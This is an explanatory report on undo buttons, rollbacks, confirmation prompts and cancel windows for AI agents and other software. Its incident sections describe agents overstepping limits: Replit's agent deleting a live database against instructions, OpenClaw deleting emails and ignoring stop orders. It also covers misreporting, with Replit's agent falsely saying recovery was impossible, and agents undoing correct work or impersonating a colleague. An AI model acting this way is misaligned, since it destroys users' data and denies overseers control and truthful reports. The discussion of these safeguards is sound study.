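*The Compensating Transaction Your Agent Never Runs* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, recommends that, before the agent runs, designers sort every tool by how reversible its actions are. These range from actions that are easy to reverse, such as soft deletion, to those that can only be compensated for, such as sending email. Another 2026 post on the site points out that compensations have side effects of their own. Cancelling a meeting, for example, notifies everyone on the invitation. Researchers have built similar transaction systems for home devices, where relocking a door may come too late.

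### Where reversal breaks down

A rollback can restore only what the system controls or has recorded. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account's name, because the chat system stored it.

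The same researchers examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using a language model to label each one. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy, so a restored agent would probably have made the same error again. Detecting the error was an even bigger obstacle. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the task failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because a model assigned the labels and most of the tasks involved answering questions, the exact proportions may not hold for agents that edit files or send email.

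Compensations can also fail. The ticket system may be down, or the bank's deadline for reversing a transfer may have passed. Retrying is risky when the first attempt might have worked. If a refund request times out and the program repeats it, the customer may get the money twice. Like the original actions, compensations therefore need idempotency keys, which tianpan.co also recommends.

Agents make idempotency keys less reliable. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, then crashes, and the system restores it to a point before the payment. An ordinary program would send the same request again with the same key, and the bank would ignore it. An agent writes a new request, perhaps with a different description, and the bank may treat it as a new payment. *ACRFence*, a paper from March 2026, calls this a "semantic rollback attack" and warns that a restored agent may also reuse a permission it had already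 used up.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) records each outside action before starting it. If a crash leaves the outcome unclear, it marks the action "unknown" and doesn't repeat it blindly. Chen and colleagues likewise resend a message only with evidence that the first attempt did not complete. This caution avoids duplicate payments, but some tasks will stay unfinished until a person finds out what happened. Planarian reduces a related risk by leaving the agent's memory intact after a rollback and telling the agent that the rollback happened, so it can see what it has already tried.

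Later work may also depend on the step that someone wants to undo. If a colleague copies the lamp's price into a printed catalogue, restoring the file leaves the catalogue wrong. Cordon tracks which results fed into which later actions, but only for actions that pass through it. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more steps can build on it. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the visible failure was 67% of the run.

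### When the reversal is the mistake

Undo buttons are designed on the assumption that whoever presses them is right that something went wrong. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested what agents do when that assumption is false. In each of 365 tasks, the agent started with correct work, either its own or inherited from an earlier session, and was then falsely told that this work had caused a problem. The files contained evidence supporting the work, but the agent could not get the facts needed to settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

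In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for an error. The site had no replacement certificate, and removing the setting would cut off secure connections to it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged both facts and removed the setting anyway.

Agents running in Claude Code damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60.06% of runs, depending on which of 14 models they used. These rates include deletions, weakened security and data sent to the wrong place, as well as rollbacks of good changes. Stronger models generally did less damage, but when they did damage correct work, they had often already found and cited the evidence that it was correct.

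The researchers then tried three interventions on two of the models, running each model in four agent programs. Without intervention, the agents damaged correct work in 41.89% of runs.

- A written rule told the agent not to reverse verified work without new evidence that it could check. Damage fell to 13.15%.
- A gate blocked destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time. Damage fell to 11.91%.
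- A gate that switched on only when the recent conversation showed signs of a false confession or ignored evidence reduced damage to 10.82%.

These are large reductions, and the simple written rule achieved most of the benefit. But every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that refused to reverse anything would have scored perfectly. The test didn't measure how often the same safeguards would block a justified reversal, and a system that makes undo too hard brings back the original problem. The second intervention also reintroduces up-front confirmation by adding a question before the undo.

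Software can also protect users by making the undo itself reversible. Before rewinding their email server, Brown and Patterson took a snapshot of its current state, so an administrator who rewound it by mistake could restore that state. A reversible rewind took almost ten minutes on their equipment, compared with eight seconds for the storage system's built-in restore, which destroyed all later snapshots. They attributed the difference to the storage system's limited controls and expected better ones to remove most of it. A saved copy of the certificate setting would have helped in the same way, although visitors would have had no secure connection until someone noticed the problem and restored the setting.

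## Experiments on prompts, delays and vetoes

An outbox or a rollback usually stops or reverses an action only if a person objects. Researchers have run several experiments on how often people object when software gives them the chance, though more of these experiments tested prompts than countdowns.

### One dangerous command per session

The cost model's figure of 13.6% for the share of dangerous commands that asking the user catches comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one of Claude Code's permission prompts showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

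Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, an automated check meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 89% of them. The totals and the two cells where tester and check disagreed come from Anthropic, and the other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
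| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of them. Having a person approve every command as well would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, a small gain for so many prompts.

In the cost model, the average loss per command is 10 without protection. A check this good reduces it to 1.1, while a question reduces it only to 8.64. A cancel window would match the check only if people cancelled 89% of wrong commands in time. But a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones, and Anthropic's account of the experiment doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or the check would have stopped, so nobody can weigh the extra safety against the harmless work it would block.

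The check doesn't get rid of questions either. When it blocks a command, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. With the check, people would see fewer questions and might read them more carefully, but the experiment didn't test that.

Developers would probably do better on their own code, though it's hard to know by how much. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which people did a banking task while researchers showed them increasingly alarming signs that it was unsafe. Two thirds of the people playing a role ignored every sign, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. Anthropic's testers had nothing of their own to lose, so 13.6% may be too low for real users. But people who know they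 are being evaluated may take more care than usual. With over a thousand testers, chance would move the figure by only about two percentage points either way, so the artificial setting is a much bigger source of doubt than the sample size.

The drop from about 17% caught early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts also needs some caution, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The figures therefore compare different people rather than track one person getting tired. If the researchers didn't randomize when that command appeared, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who click fastest.

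Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and in its announcement it promotes auto mode partly by saying that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. An independent replication would therefore be useful, though the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for a slight bias in the design to explain.

The bigger limitation for choosing between asking for confirmation and offering undo is that no group had an undo button or a cancel window. Nothing happened after a tester approved the command, so there was no odd result to notice or undo.

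### Repetition, waiting and typing

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues controlled the number of prompts directly. They had 872 people dismiss as many copies of a dialog box as they could in five minutes. At first, a status line in the box counted the boxes so far, and only "yes" worked. Then the status line changed to an instruction to press "no" to finish early. The researchers recorded who pressed "no" the first time the instruction appeared.

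With a plain box, 14% did, and 61% never did. The other versions tried to draw attention to the status line by colouring it, making people wait, or making them do something with the text before "yes" would work.

That experiment used heavy repetition for everyone, so it couldn't show how much of the inattention came from repetition. A follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, *Harder to Ignore?*, added groups who had seen the box only a few times. With the plain box, the share of people who responded fell to about a third after heavy repetition. That drop is close to the one in Anthropic's experiment, but differences between fast and careful clickers can't explain it here, because the researchers decided how much repetition each group got. Lorrie Cranor later charted the results for each design in a talk, *Conducting Usable Security Studies*. The table combines the two experiments.

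| Version of the box | Pressed "no" the first time | Effect of more repetition in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14% | fewer people responded |
| Yellow text on black | 15% | fewer people responded |
| Moving highlight, with a wait | 59% | fewer people responded |
| Text that appears gradually | 56% | fewer people responded |
| Sweep the mouse across the text | 58% | no decline |
| Retype the text | 73% | no decline |

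Testing a prompt by showing it to people once can be misleading. The yellow text did surprisingly well in an earlier experiment where each person saw a single box, but after heavy repetition it was no better than plain text.

Waiting helped, but less as people saw more boxes. A longer wait may not help at all. In a separate experiment, 573 people saw what looked like a browser game asking for extra permissions, which were either harmless or included access to every file on the computer. Increasing the delay from five to ten seconds reduced approvals of the harmless and dangerous requests by the same amount. The extra time seems to have discouraged people from approving either request without helping them tell the two apart.

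(These waits are different from a cancel window. They came before the person could say yes, so the action stayed undone if the person walked away.)

Retyping did best and kept working under repetition, which counts against Raskin's claim that typing distracts people from the decision. But he was partly right. People in that version had to type out the status line before they could press "yes", so about a quarter of them appear to have typed an instruction to press "no" and then pressed "yes".

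Retyping was also the slowest version in the two experiments with realistic security prompts. The mouse sweep took a median of 37 seconds the first time, because people had to learn it, but under five seconds with practice. Both are impractical for an agent that asks 300 times a day, though either could be reasonable for a question that someone sees twice a year.

The dialog-box game involved no danger, and the only reward for noticing was getting to leave early. The researchers also pointed out that people annoyed by a slow box had more reason to try the "no" button, which would exaggerate the benefit of the slow designs.

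### Pilots who gave their consent

An experiment with airline pilots suggests that expertise doesn't solve the problem, so these results may not be due only to bored participants working for small payments.

Aviation researchers call up-front confirmation *management by consent*. Under *management by exception*, the automation acts unless the operator objects. A countdown with a cancel button is an example, and is level 6 on the ten-level scale.

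In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict. Either the instruction's goals were incompatible with each other, or the instruction was fine but the aircraft's automated systems were going to carry it out inappropriately.

The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They did particularly badly when the problem was how the automation would carry out the instruction, and they were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. An agent could easily cause the same kind of error. For example, someone who asks it to free up disk space may approve a cleanup command without realising that the command also deletes the backups.

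Olson and Sarter traced the failures to poor feedback about what the systems were going to do and to pilots' difficulty in predicting the systems' next actions. This isn't quite *automation bias*, the habit of trusting a machine's output over other evidence, because a pilot who can't see what the automation is about to do has no other evidence to ignore. The remedy is also different, since a display of everything the command will change might help people, but telling them to be more sceptical won't help much.

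No group in the experiment worked under management by exception, so it can't show whether a veto would have caught more or fewer conflicts. The two arrangements should differ mostly when a pilot is too busy to look at a proposal, because an ignored proposal goes ahead under management by exception but not under management by consent. Management by exception should reduce the workload, because nobody has to approve the good proposals, but it saves that effort when an unexamined proposal is most likely to get through.

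The pilots also encountered a conflict in every descent. Conflicts are presumably much rarer on real flights, and a pilot who has approved a hundred good proposals in a row has less reason to check the next one carefully. If so, the experiment makes consent seem to work better than it would in practice.

### Ten seconds to reconsider a Facebook post

People have also tried out a countdown in their everyday lives. Wang, Leon and colleagues, in *From Facebook Regrets to Facebook Privacy Nudges*, tested one with Facebook users in the summer of 2012. In surveys and interviews beforehand, they had asked people about posts they regretted, and found that many had posted while angry or excited, or had forgotten who could see the post. The researchers therefore built a browser add-on that made three changes to Facebook's page, and gave each user one of them:

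- A timer held each post for ten seconds after the user clicked "Post". During the countdown the user could cancel the post, edit it, or click "Post Now" to skip the wait.
- A row of five photographs showed people, picked at random, who would be able to see the post.
- A timer came with an automatic comment on the tone of the post, such as "Other people may perceive your post as negative".

Twenty-one people completed the trial. They used Facebook as normal for about eleven days and then with their assigned change for about twelve. Over the whole period they wrote 1,209 posts and comments.

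The timer clearly affected one man. His posts fell by more than seven a day once it appeared. He had posted about sensitive topics ten times before that and never did afterwards. He once typed "God damn. That's so cool man" but posted "Wow" instead. He said the countdown made him realise that several posts weren't necessary. But a fault in the add-on also stopped some people's posts from appearing, including his ("The application was eating my posts"), which could account for part of the drop.

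The others changed less. One man thought the delay was making him post less, but the logs showed no change. Two women mostly used the pause to fix their wording or cut something redundant, which is a real benefit but a small one compared with saving somebody's job or marriage.

Their complaints were mostly about waiting. One user's first reaction was "Why would it make me wait?", though she came to like the feature once she noticed the buttons. The man who thought he was posting less called the timer "at times annoying and at times handy". It annoyed him when he knew what he wanted to say and had to wait or click again. Some people wanted "Post Now" to be easier to see. Wang and colleagues were wary of this because people might get into the habit of dismissing the countdown without thinking.

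Several participants said they began to ignore the changes after a few days, which is some evidence that people get used to them. The specific accounts, however, concern the photographs and the comments on tone, not the plain timer.

People liked the comments on tone much less than the timer. The software rated words in isolation and missed sarcasm, and one man complained about it in a post that contained swearing. Users of the version with tone comments who saw a benefit mostly credited the delay.

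The trial was far too small to show whether the timer prevents regret. If one post in a hundred is regrettable, the whole trial would contain about twelve such posts, or roughly two for each version of the page before the change and two after it, which is too few to detect a difference. It therefore hardly matters that the article reports in its introduction that the logs showed no statistically significant effect, but later says that the researchers didn't attempt any statistical tests.

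A second trial ran for six weeks with 28 people and combined the ten-second timer with the reminder about who would see the post. Cranor, who worked on both trials, said it was still difficult to measure a significant change in behaviour with so few people. Some participants found the new version made them stop and think. One who disliked it said that no design could protect people who post while upset, because "it's human nature to be stupid sometimes". Since the trial tested the two features together, any benefit could have come from the reminder rather than the timer.

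The surveys also show why ten seconds will often be too short. One woman uploading a video of her daughter's first steps accidentally uploaded a private video too. She found out the next day, when she logged in and saw the comments. People usually notice slips like this faster than other errors, but nothing on her screen had made this one obvious. A countdown that showed both videos might have helped her catch the mistake, but one that showed only "Your post will be published in 3 seconds" probably wouldn't have.

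### Counting what people take back

Researchers can't easily ask people about every error, so some count the actions people reverse on their own. They expect a good prompt to reduce that number.

Twitter ran a much larger test than the Facebook trials. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) reports a controlled test of a prompt that gave people a chance to reconsider an offensive tweet before posting it. Each group wrote more than 100,000 tweets that qualified for the prompt. The prompt reduced offensive content. The researchers expected people who had paused to think to delete fewer of their tweets later, but deletions didn't change significantly.

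The simplest reading is that the prompt doesn't prevent regret, though deletions are only a rough measure of regret. People delete tweets for many reasons, and they leave many regrettable ones up because they never notice the problem or because everyone has already seen them. An author can also mean what they say in an offensive tweet, in which case the prompt may help other people without sparing the author any regret.

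Adelman and colleagues had more success with a similar measure in their hospital trial. They counted orders that clinicians retracted within minutes and then placed for another patient, a pattern known as *retract-and-reorder*. Hardly anyone does this on purpose, so it is a good sign that the first order was for the wrong patient. The measure also doesn't depend on staff reporting their own errors. By this measure, re-entering the patient's details cut the odds of an error by 40%, compared with 16% for a single click.

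That difference fits the dialog-box experiments, where retyping also did best. The hospital result is more persuasive because the clinicians were caring for real patients.

The measure misses errors that nobody noticed, though, and that affects what the 40% means. Suppose that clinicians with no check place 100 wrong-patient orders, retract 70 of them within minutes and never notice the other 30. Forced re-entry then reduces the measured errors by 40%, from 70 to 42. Two quite different things could lie behind that:

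| | Retracted within minutes | Never noticed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Re-entry prevents both kinds equally | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Re-entry prevents only errors that clinicians would have noticed anyway | 42 | 30 | 72 |

The trial would give the same result in both cases. In the last row, re-entry prevents none of the errors that cancelling afterwards misses. It still helps, because a nurse might act on a wrong order in the few minutes before it is cancelled, and re-entry stops that order from being placed. But a hospital that already made cancelling quick and safe would gain less from re-entry than one would expect from the 40% figure.

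A prompt might lower the count without preventing an error. A clinician who has just confirmed the patient's identity may feel sure of it, not look again, and so not notice an error they would otherwise have retracted. This seems unlikely to explain much of a 40% drop, especially when clinicians have to type the details themselves. It is a bigger concern for the 16% drop from a prompt that takes a single click.

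### Testing undo against a question

None of these experiments gave one group a confirmation prompt and another group an undo button for the same task. The closest one involving AI agents is the 48-person experiment by Zhou and colleagues, but it compared checks during a task with a single check at the end. Zhou and colleagues also assumed that the agent could redo any step, which is what is in doubt in arguments about undo.

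A direct test wouldn't need an enormous sample. Suppose that people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when asked to confirm them, as in Anthropic's experiment, and catch and reverse 20% when given an undo button. With about 530 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic hired almost exactly that many testers in total.

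Choosing the errors fairly is harder. A planted command that looks dangerous on the screen favours the confirmation prompt, because people can see the danger before anything runs, while an error that shows up only in the result favours undo. Researchers can't plant people's own slips, so they would have to let people work long enough to make some.

The test would also need realistic consequences, such as a missing file that someone eventually looks for or a message that a colleague reads and answers. The researchers could then measure the harm left after an hour or a day, as well as which button people pressed. A fair test would include some actions that people can only partly reverse, because if every planted error were a deleted file that the computer could restore perfectly, undo would have a large advantage built into the design.

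## Records and incidents from software in use

Until someone runs a test like that, the best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from product logs and accounts of incidents. The logs cover far more people than any experiment, but they don't show whether people were paying attention when they clicked.

### From approving to interrupting

People who have used Claude Code for longer approve fewer of its actions one by one. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around ten sessions stopped the agent during 5% of its turns, and more experienced users during about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

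Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each action in advance and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the change is people finding the setting that turns this off. The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The figures cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February was averaging about five a day.

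A higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean that people catch more dangerous actions. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their likely reason. In 32%, the user wanted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous command did not appear as a separate common reason, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

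Independent data suggest that people mostly object after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from software developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users in this group interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But they pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the result, rejecting it or reporting that it didn't work.

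Complaints after the fact were about ten times as common as interruptions, which fits the earlier finding that people notice wrong plans mainly from their results. The difference may also reflect the short median turn of about 20 seconds, since letting the agent finish is often easier than stopping it. A language model labelled the complaints, and many probably concerned taste rather than harm.

Programmers can wait to check an agent's code because bad code is easy to throw away. An agent's edits stay in the developer's working folder until the developer *commits* them (saves them as a permanent version). The users Baumann and colleagues studied routinely discarded agents' work. Only about 59% of the code agents wrote survived into a commit, and people deleted roughly 30% themselves.

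Undo doesn't catch every problem. When agents wrote nearly all the committed code, developers kept more of what the agent produced (65%), but these commits introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as commits people wrote alone. A program with a security hole can look fine when its owner runs it, so the owner has no reason to undo anything.

### How many actions are irreversible

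Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

Claude made these judgements too, from the context of each action. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data. Claude could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test, and it could not see everything that happened afterwards, such as whether a customer's own software held an email for review.

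Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and it is unusually easy to test and reverse. Even if none of the coding actions were irreversible, the rate of irreversible actions among the rest would be only about 1.6%. The bigger problem is that the average covers very different agents. An agent that only reads company documents may never do anything irreversible, while one that answers customers takes an irreversible action with every reply.

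Sampling single actions also makes the risk of a whole task look smaller than it is. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that carries out 300 actions would take 2.4 irreversible ones on average. That is a lot for a system running unattended, but few enough to ask a person about. If the software could recognise those actions beforehand, a person who needs ten seconds per question would spend 24 seconds answering, compared with 50 minutes to confirm all 300. The other 298 or so could go ahead with an undo button.

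People seem to be less involved in more complex tasks. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### Why 97% approval doesn't prove inattention

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and argued that the high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate isn't enough to establish it, because most of the commands are harmless and careful users would approve them too.

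Suppose 100 of every 10,000 commands are wrong. One group of users reads every prompt and refuses all 100. Another group catches only 13.6% of them, the same rate as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment. Both groups also refuse some harmless commands, perhaps because they want the job done differently.

| Out of 10,000 prompts | Careful readers | Users who click by habit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong commands refused | 100 | 14 |
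| Harmless commands refused | 200 | 286 |
| Commands approved | 9,700 | 9,700 |

The approval rate is 97% in both columns, but the second group lets through 86 wrong commands and the first lets through none. Telling the two groups apart requires knowing which commands were wrong, as the researchers did in the experiment.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is better evidence that people read at least some questions.

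What users do to avoid the prompts is more telling. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allow any command at all, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule sounds narrower but hardly is, since a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a direct command can. (Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.)

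Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Someone who turns off the checks approves future commands without seeing them. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still receive.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 in which users approved actions manually with sessions in auto mode, where an automated check replaces most of the approval questions. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database would score 7 out of 10 for severity. Harmful actions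 that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

The gap held at every level of severity and is in the same direction as the one in the experiment with paid testers. But these rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. For example, manual and automated modes could be equally dangerous, with the same number of sessions and 60 seriously harmful ones each. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%.

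Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, so anyone who follows this advice will use manual approval for the work where a bad command does the most damage. A fairer comparison would assign the mode at random, or at least match sessions by task.

The severity scale also doesn't measure how much harm remained afterwards. A company that restores its deleted rows within minutes has suffered much less than one that has no copy. Other harm starts at once and is hard to repair. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it. If the report had been published, removing the page later would not have removed any copies people had downloaded.

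### Recalling email

Outlook customers tried to recall sent emails 800,000 times a day and succeeded 40% of the time, according to figures Microsoft gave in 2019 and repeated in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023). At that rate, about 480,000 attempts failed each day.

The old recall often failed because it worked through the recipient's copy of Outlook for Windows, which had to be open, and it could not delete a message that the recipient had read or moved to a subfolder. In *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023), Microsoft introduced a version that deletes the message directly from the mailbox on its servers, whichever email program the recipient uses. Microsoft reported a success rate above 90%, based on several months of use by its own employees.

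Success means something different in the two versions, however. The new version deletes messages even after people have read them, unless an administrator turns that off. If a manager reads the salary file at 9:00 and it is deleted at 9:05, the recall counts as a success. The 90% is therefore the rate at which the software removes messages, whether or not anyone has read them. Microsoft doesn't say how much of the improvement comes from unread messages that the old version couldn't reach and how much comes from messages that people had already read.

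At first, the new version of Message Recall removed messages silently, which could puzzle people who had already read them. Neowin's *Microsoft announces new updates for Message Recall feature in Exchange Online* describes the optional notices that Microsoft added in response.

Recall still can't retrieve a copy that someone has forwarded by hand. It also worked only within a single organisation until August 2026, when Microsoft began letting organisations accept recalls from outsiders they trust. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) says this is off by default, so a sender who misses the cancel window still can't recall most emails to other companies and has to write and apologise.

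### Deleting chat messages

Chat companies run the servers at both ends of a conversation, so they can let senders delete a message for everyone in it, and several have extended the time limit for doing so. WhatsApp allowed seven minutes when it introduced the feature in 2017 and now allows up to two days, according to *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026). Signal allows 24 hours. The Korean service KakaoTalk extended its limit from five minutes to 24 hours in August 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KakaoTalk Message Deletion Window Extended from 5 Minutes to 24 Hours*.

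Longer windows give people more time to notice errors, but they also give the recipient more time to read the message.

There seems to be no published rate for how often the recipient has already seen a message when the sender deletes it, although companies could calculate one. Smarsh's *Handling Deleted Messages* explains that the company's archiving service for businesses labels each deleted WhatsApp message according to whether the recipient had read it. Comparing those labels across different delays between sending and deletion would show how quickly an undo window loses its value.

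In *Oops*, Warner, Lascau and colleagues (2021) surveyed 401 people about message deletion in general, then asked 70 about an error they had tried to fix and 68 about a message somebody else had deleted. Most people knew they could delete messages but seldom did. Those who did mainly wanted to avoid confusing the other person, and for that purpose it may not matter much whether the message has been read.

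Deletion also tends to leave a visible trace. Warner and colleagues found that people who noticed a deletion became curious and made up explanations, and senders worried that the explanations would be unflattering. A dull message sent to the wrong person might attract less attention if the sender did not delete it.

Some people don't know whether deleting a message also removes it from the recipient's phone. Schnitzler, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *User Perception and Expectations on Deleting Instant Messages*, asked 125 visitors to a university cafeteria to send and delete a message, then predict whether it had disappeared from the other phone. WhatsApp offered separate choices to delete "for me" or "for everyone", and 80% of those using it predicted correctly. Skype had a single "Delete" button that removed the message for everyone, and only 49% of its users predicted correctly. A user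 who expects the button to delete only their own copy has no reason to try it after sending a message by mistake, even when it would work.

### A deleted database and a false report

Incident reports can show why a safeguard worked or failed in one case, which usage figures can't, but they can't show how often either happens. Public cases also tend to involve well-known people or dramatic losses, and people rarely post about an undo button that worked as intended.

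In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, was building software with an AI agent made by Replit when the agent deleted his live database. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

The agent admitted the deletion but, according to Lemkin's posts from the time, reproduced by LatestLY, told him that a rollback was impossible. He then posted that "the rollback did work". Lemkin got the data back, but accounts differ on how. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually, while a Replit spokesperson told IT Brew (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*) that saved "checkpoints" made the recovery possible.

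Restoring the data depended on a saved copy, which still existed when Lemkin found out, so speed hardly mattered. The agent's false report was the main threat to the recovery, because a user who believed it might have given up. Backups also expire. Under the current terms in Replit's *Data recovery*, customers can restore a live database to any point in the past seven or 28 days, depending on their plan, so someone on the shorter plan who believed the agent for eight days would be too late.

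Replit's spokesperson said the company now makes the agent search its documentation before answering such questions. Software that checked for copies itself and showed a restore button would be safer still, because users wouldn't have to rely on the agent's description. The mistake also calls for some caution about Anthropic's 0.8% figure, because a model judged what was reversible there too.

Fortune reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also announced an automatic separation between the database an agent works on and the one customers use, along with a mode in which the agent can only plan. The agent could ignore Lemkin's instruction to ask first, but with the databases separated, an agent working on the test copy can't delete the live one.

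### An agent that didn't stop

The same weakness appeared in February 2026, when Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she had told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The agent had followed such instructions for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her real inbox, which was much larger.

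Yue saw it happening and sent the agent messages ordering it to stop, but they had no effect. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the screenshots she posted of these messages. She wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was running.

Press reports of the incident, including those by Krebs on Security and Fortune (2026), rely on Yue's posts. The OECD entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) is an AI-written summary, so it doesn't independently confirm the story. Still, Yue witnessed the incident directly, published screenshots, and was embarrassed by the story, so there is little reason to doubt the outline.

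Barrientos, in *Meta AI Safety Expert Loses Control of Her Own AI Agent*, identifies *context compaction* as the likely cause. When a conversation grows too long for a model to handle, the program replaces the older parts with a summary. Here, the summary apparently left out the instruction not to act. The test inbox was probably too small to trigger the problem, which would explain why the agent had behaved well for weeks.

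Yue had notice and recognised the error while the agent was still deleting, so under the cost model she had done everything a supervisor could. But she could only try to stop the agent remotely by sending it a chat message, and it kept working, so she continued to lose emails until she reached the computer.

A stop button should therefore not depend on the agent's cooperation. A separate program could end the agent's process or withdraw its access to the mailbox as soon as the user presses the button. The same program could hold the approval rule, so that no summary could remove it. A late stop would have been a nuisance if the agent had been moving emails to a trash folder, but if it had been sending emails, every second the user spent running to the computer could have done lasting harm.

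### When "Undo All" destroys the work

The programming tool Cursor shows "Keep All" and "Undo All" buttons after an agent has edited several files. In early 2026, a user reported on the company's forum (*Undo All in multi-file edits is too easy to trigger*) that the buttons sat side by side and that "Undo All" discarded every pending change without a confirmation prompt. The user had already lost code by clicking the wrong one. Someone replied that this was a known problem and that several people had lost work because of it.

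In another thread, *Undo All confirmation*, a user aimed for the chat box, hit the button just above it, and lost over an hour's work. A commenter added that the undo shortcut, Ctrl+Z, may or may not restore the changes.

These users knew immediately what they had done wrong, but they needed a saved copy, and whether they had one depended on luck and habit. The forum reply suggested three places to look: Git, Cursor's checkpoints, and the editor's local file history. A Git commit made before the agent started doesn't contain the agent's edits, which are what "Undo All" discards. Only a checkpoint or a history entry from after the edits would have them.

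Users in both threads ask for a confirmation box. People might read it, because they would rarely see it and it could show how many files they were about to lose. A more reliable fix would be to save the agent's edits before discarding them and offer a "Restore" button, much as Brown and Patterson's email server saved its current state before a rewind. The first user also suggested moving "Undo All" away from "Keep All", which would prevent some of the slips without adding a confirmation step.

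## Devices that count down before acting

Some physical devices have used cancel windows for decades. A burglar alarm waits before it calls for help, and a remotely controlled garage door flashes and beeps before it closes. More recently, phones have begun counting down before they report a car crash. None of these actions can be fully undone afterward, because the police may have already set out or the door may have already hit someone. The countdown therefore has to reach a person who can respond, and some devices do this much more reliably than others.

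### A burglar alarm's two windows

Between 94% and 98% of burglar alarm calls in the United States are false, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Problem of False Burglar Alarms*. American police responded to about 36 million alarms in 2002, and each false one takes about 20 minutes, usually for two officers. Many false alarms happen because someone types the wrong code, leaves a door open while setting the alarm, or forgets that the dog can set it off.

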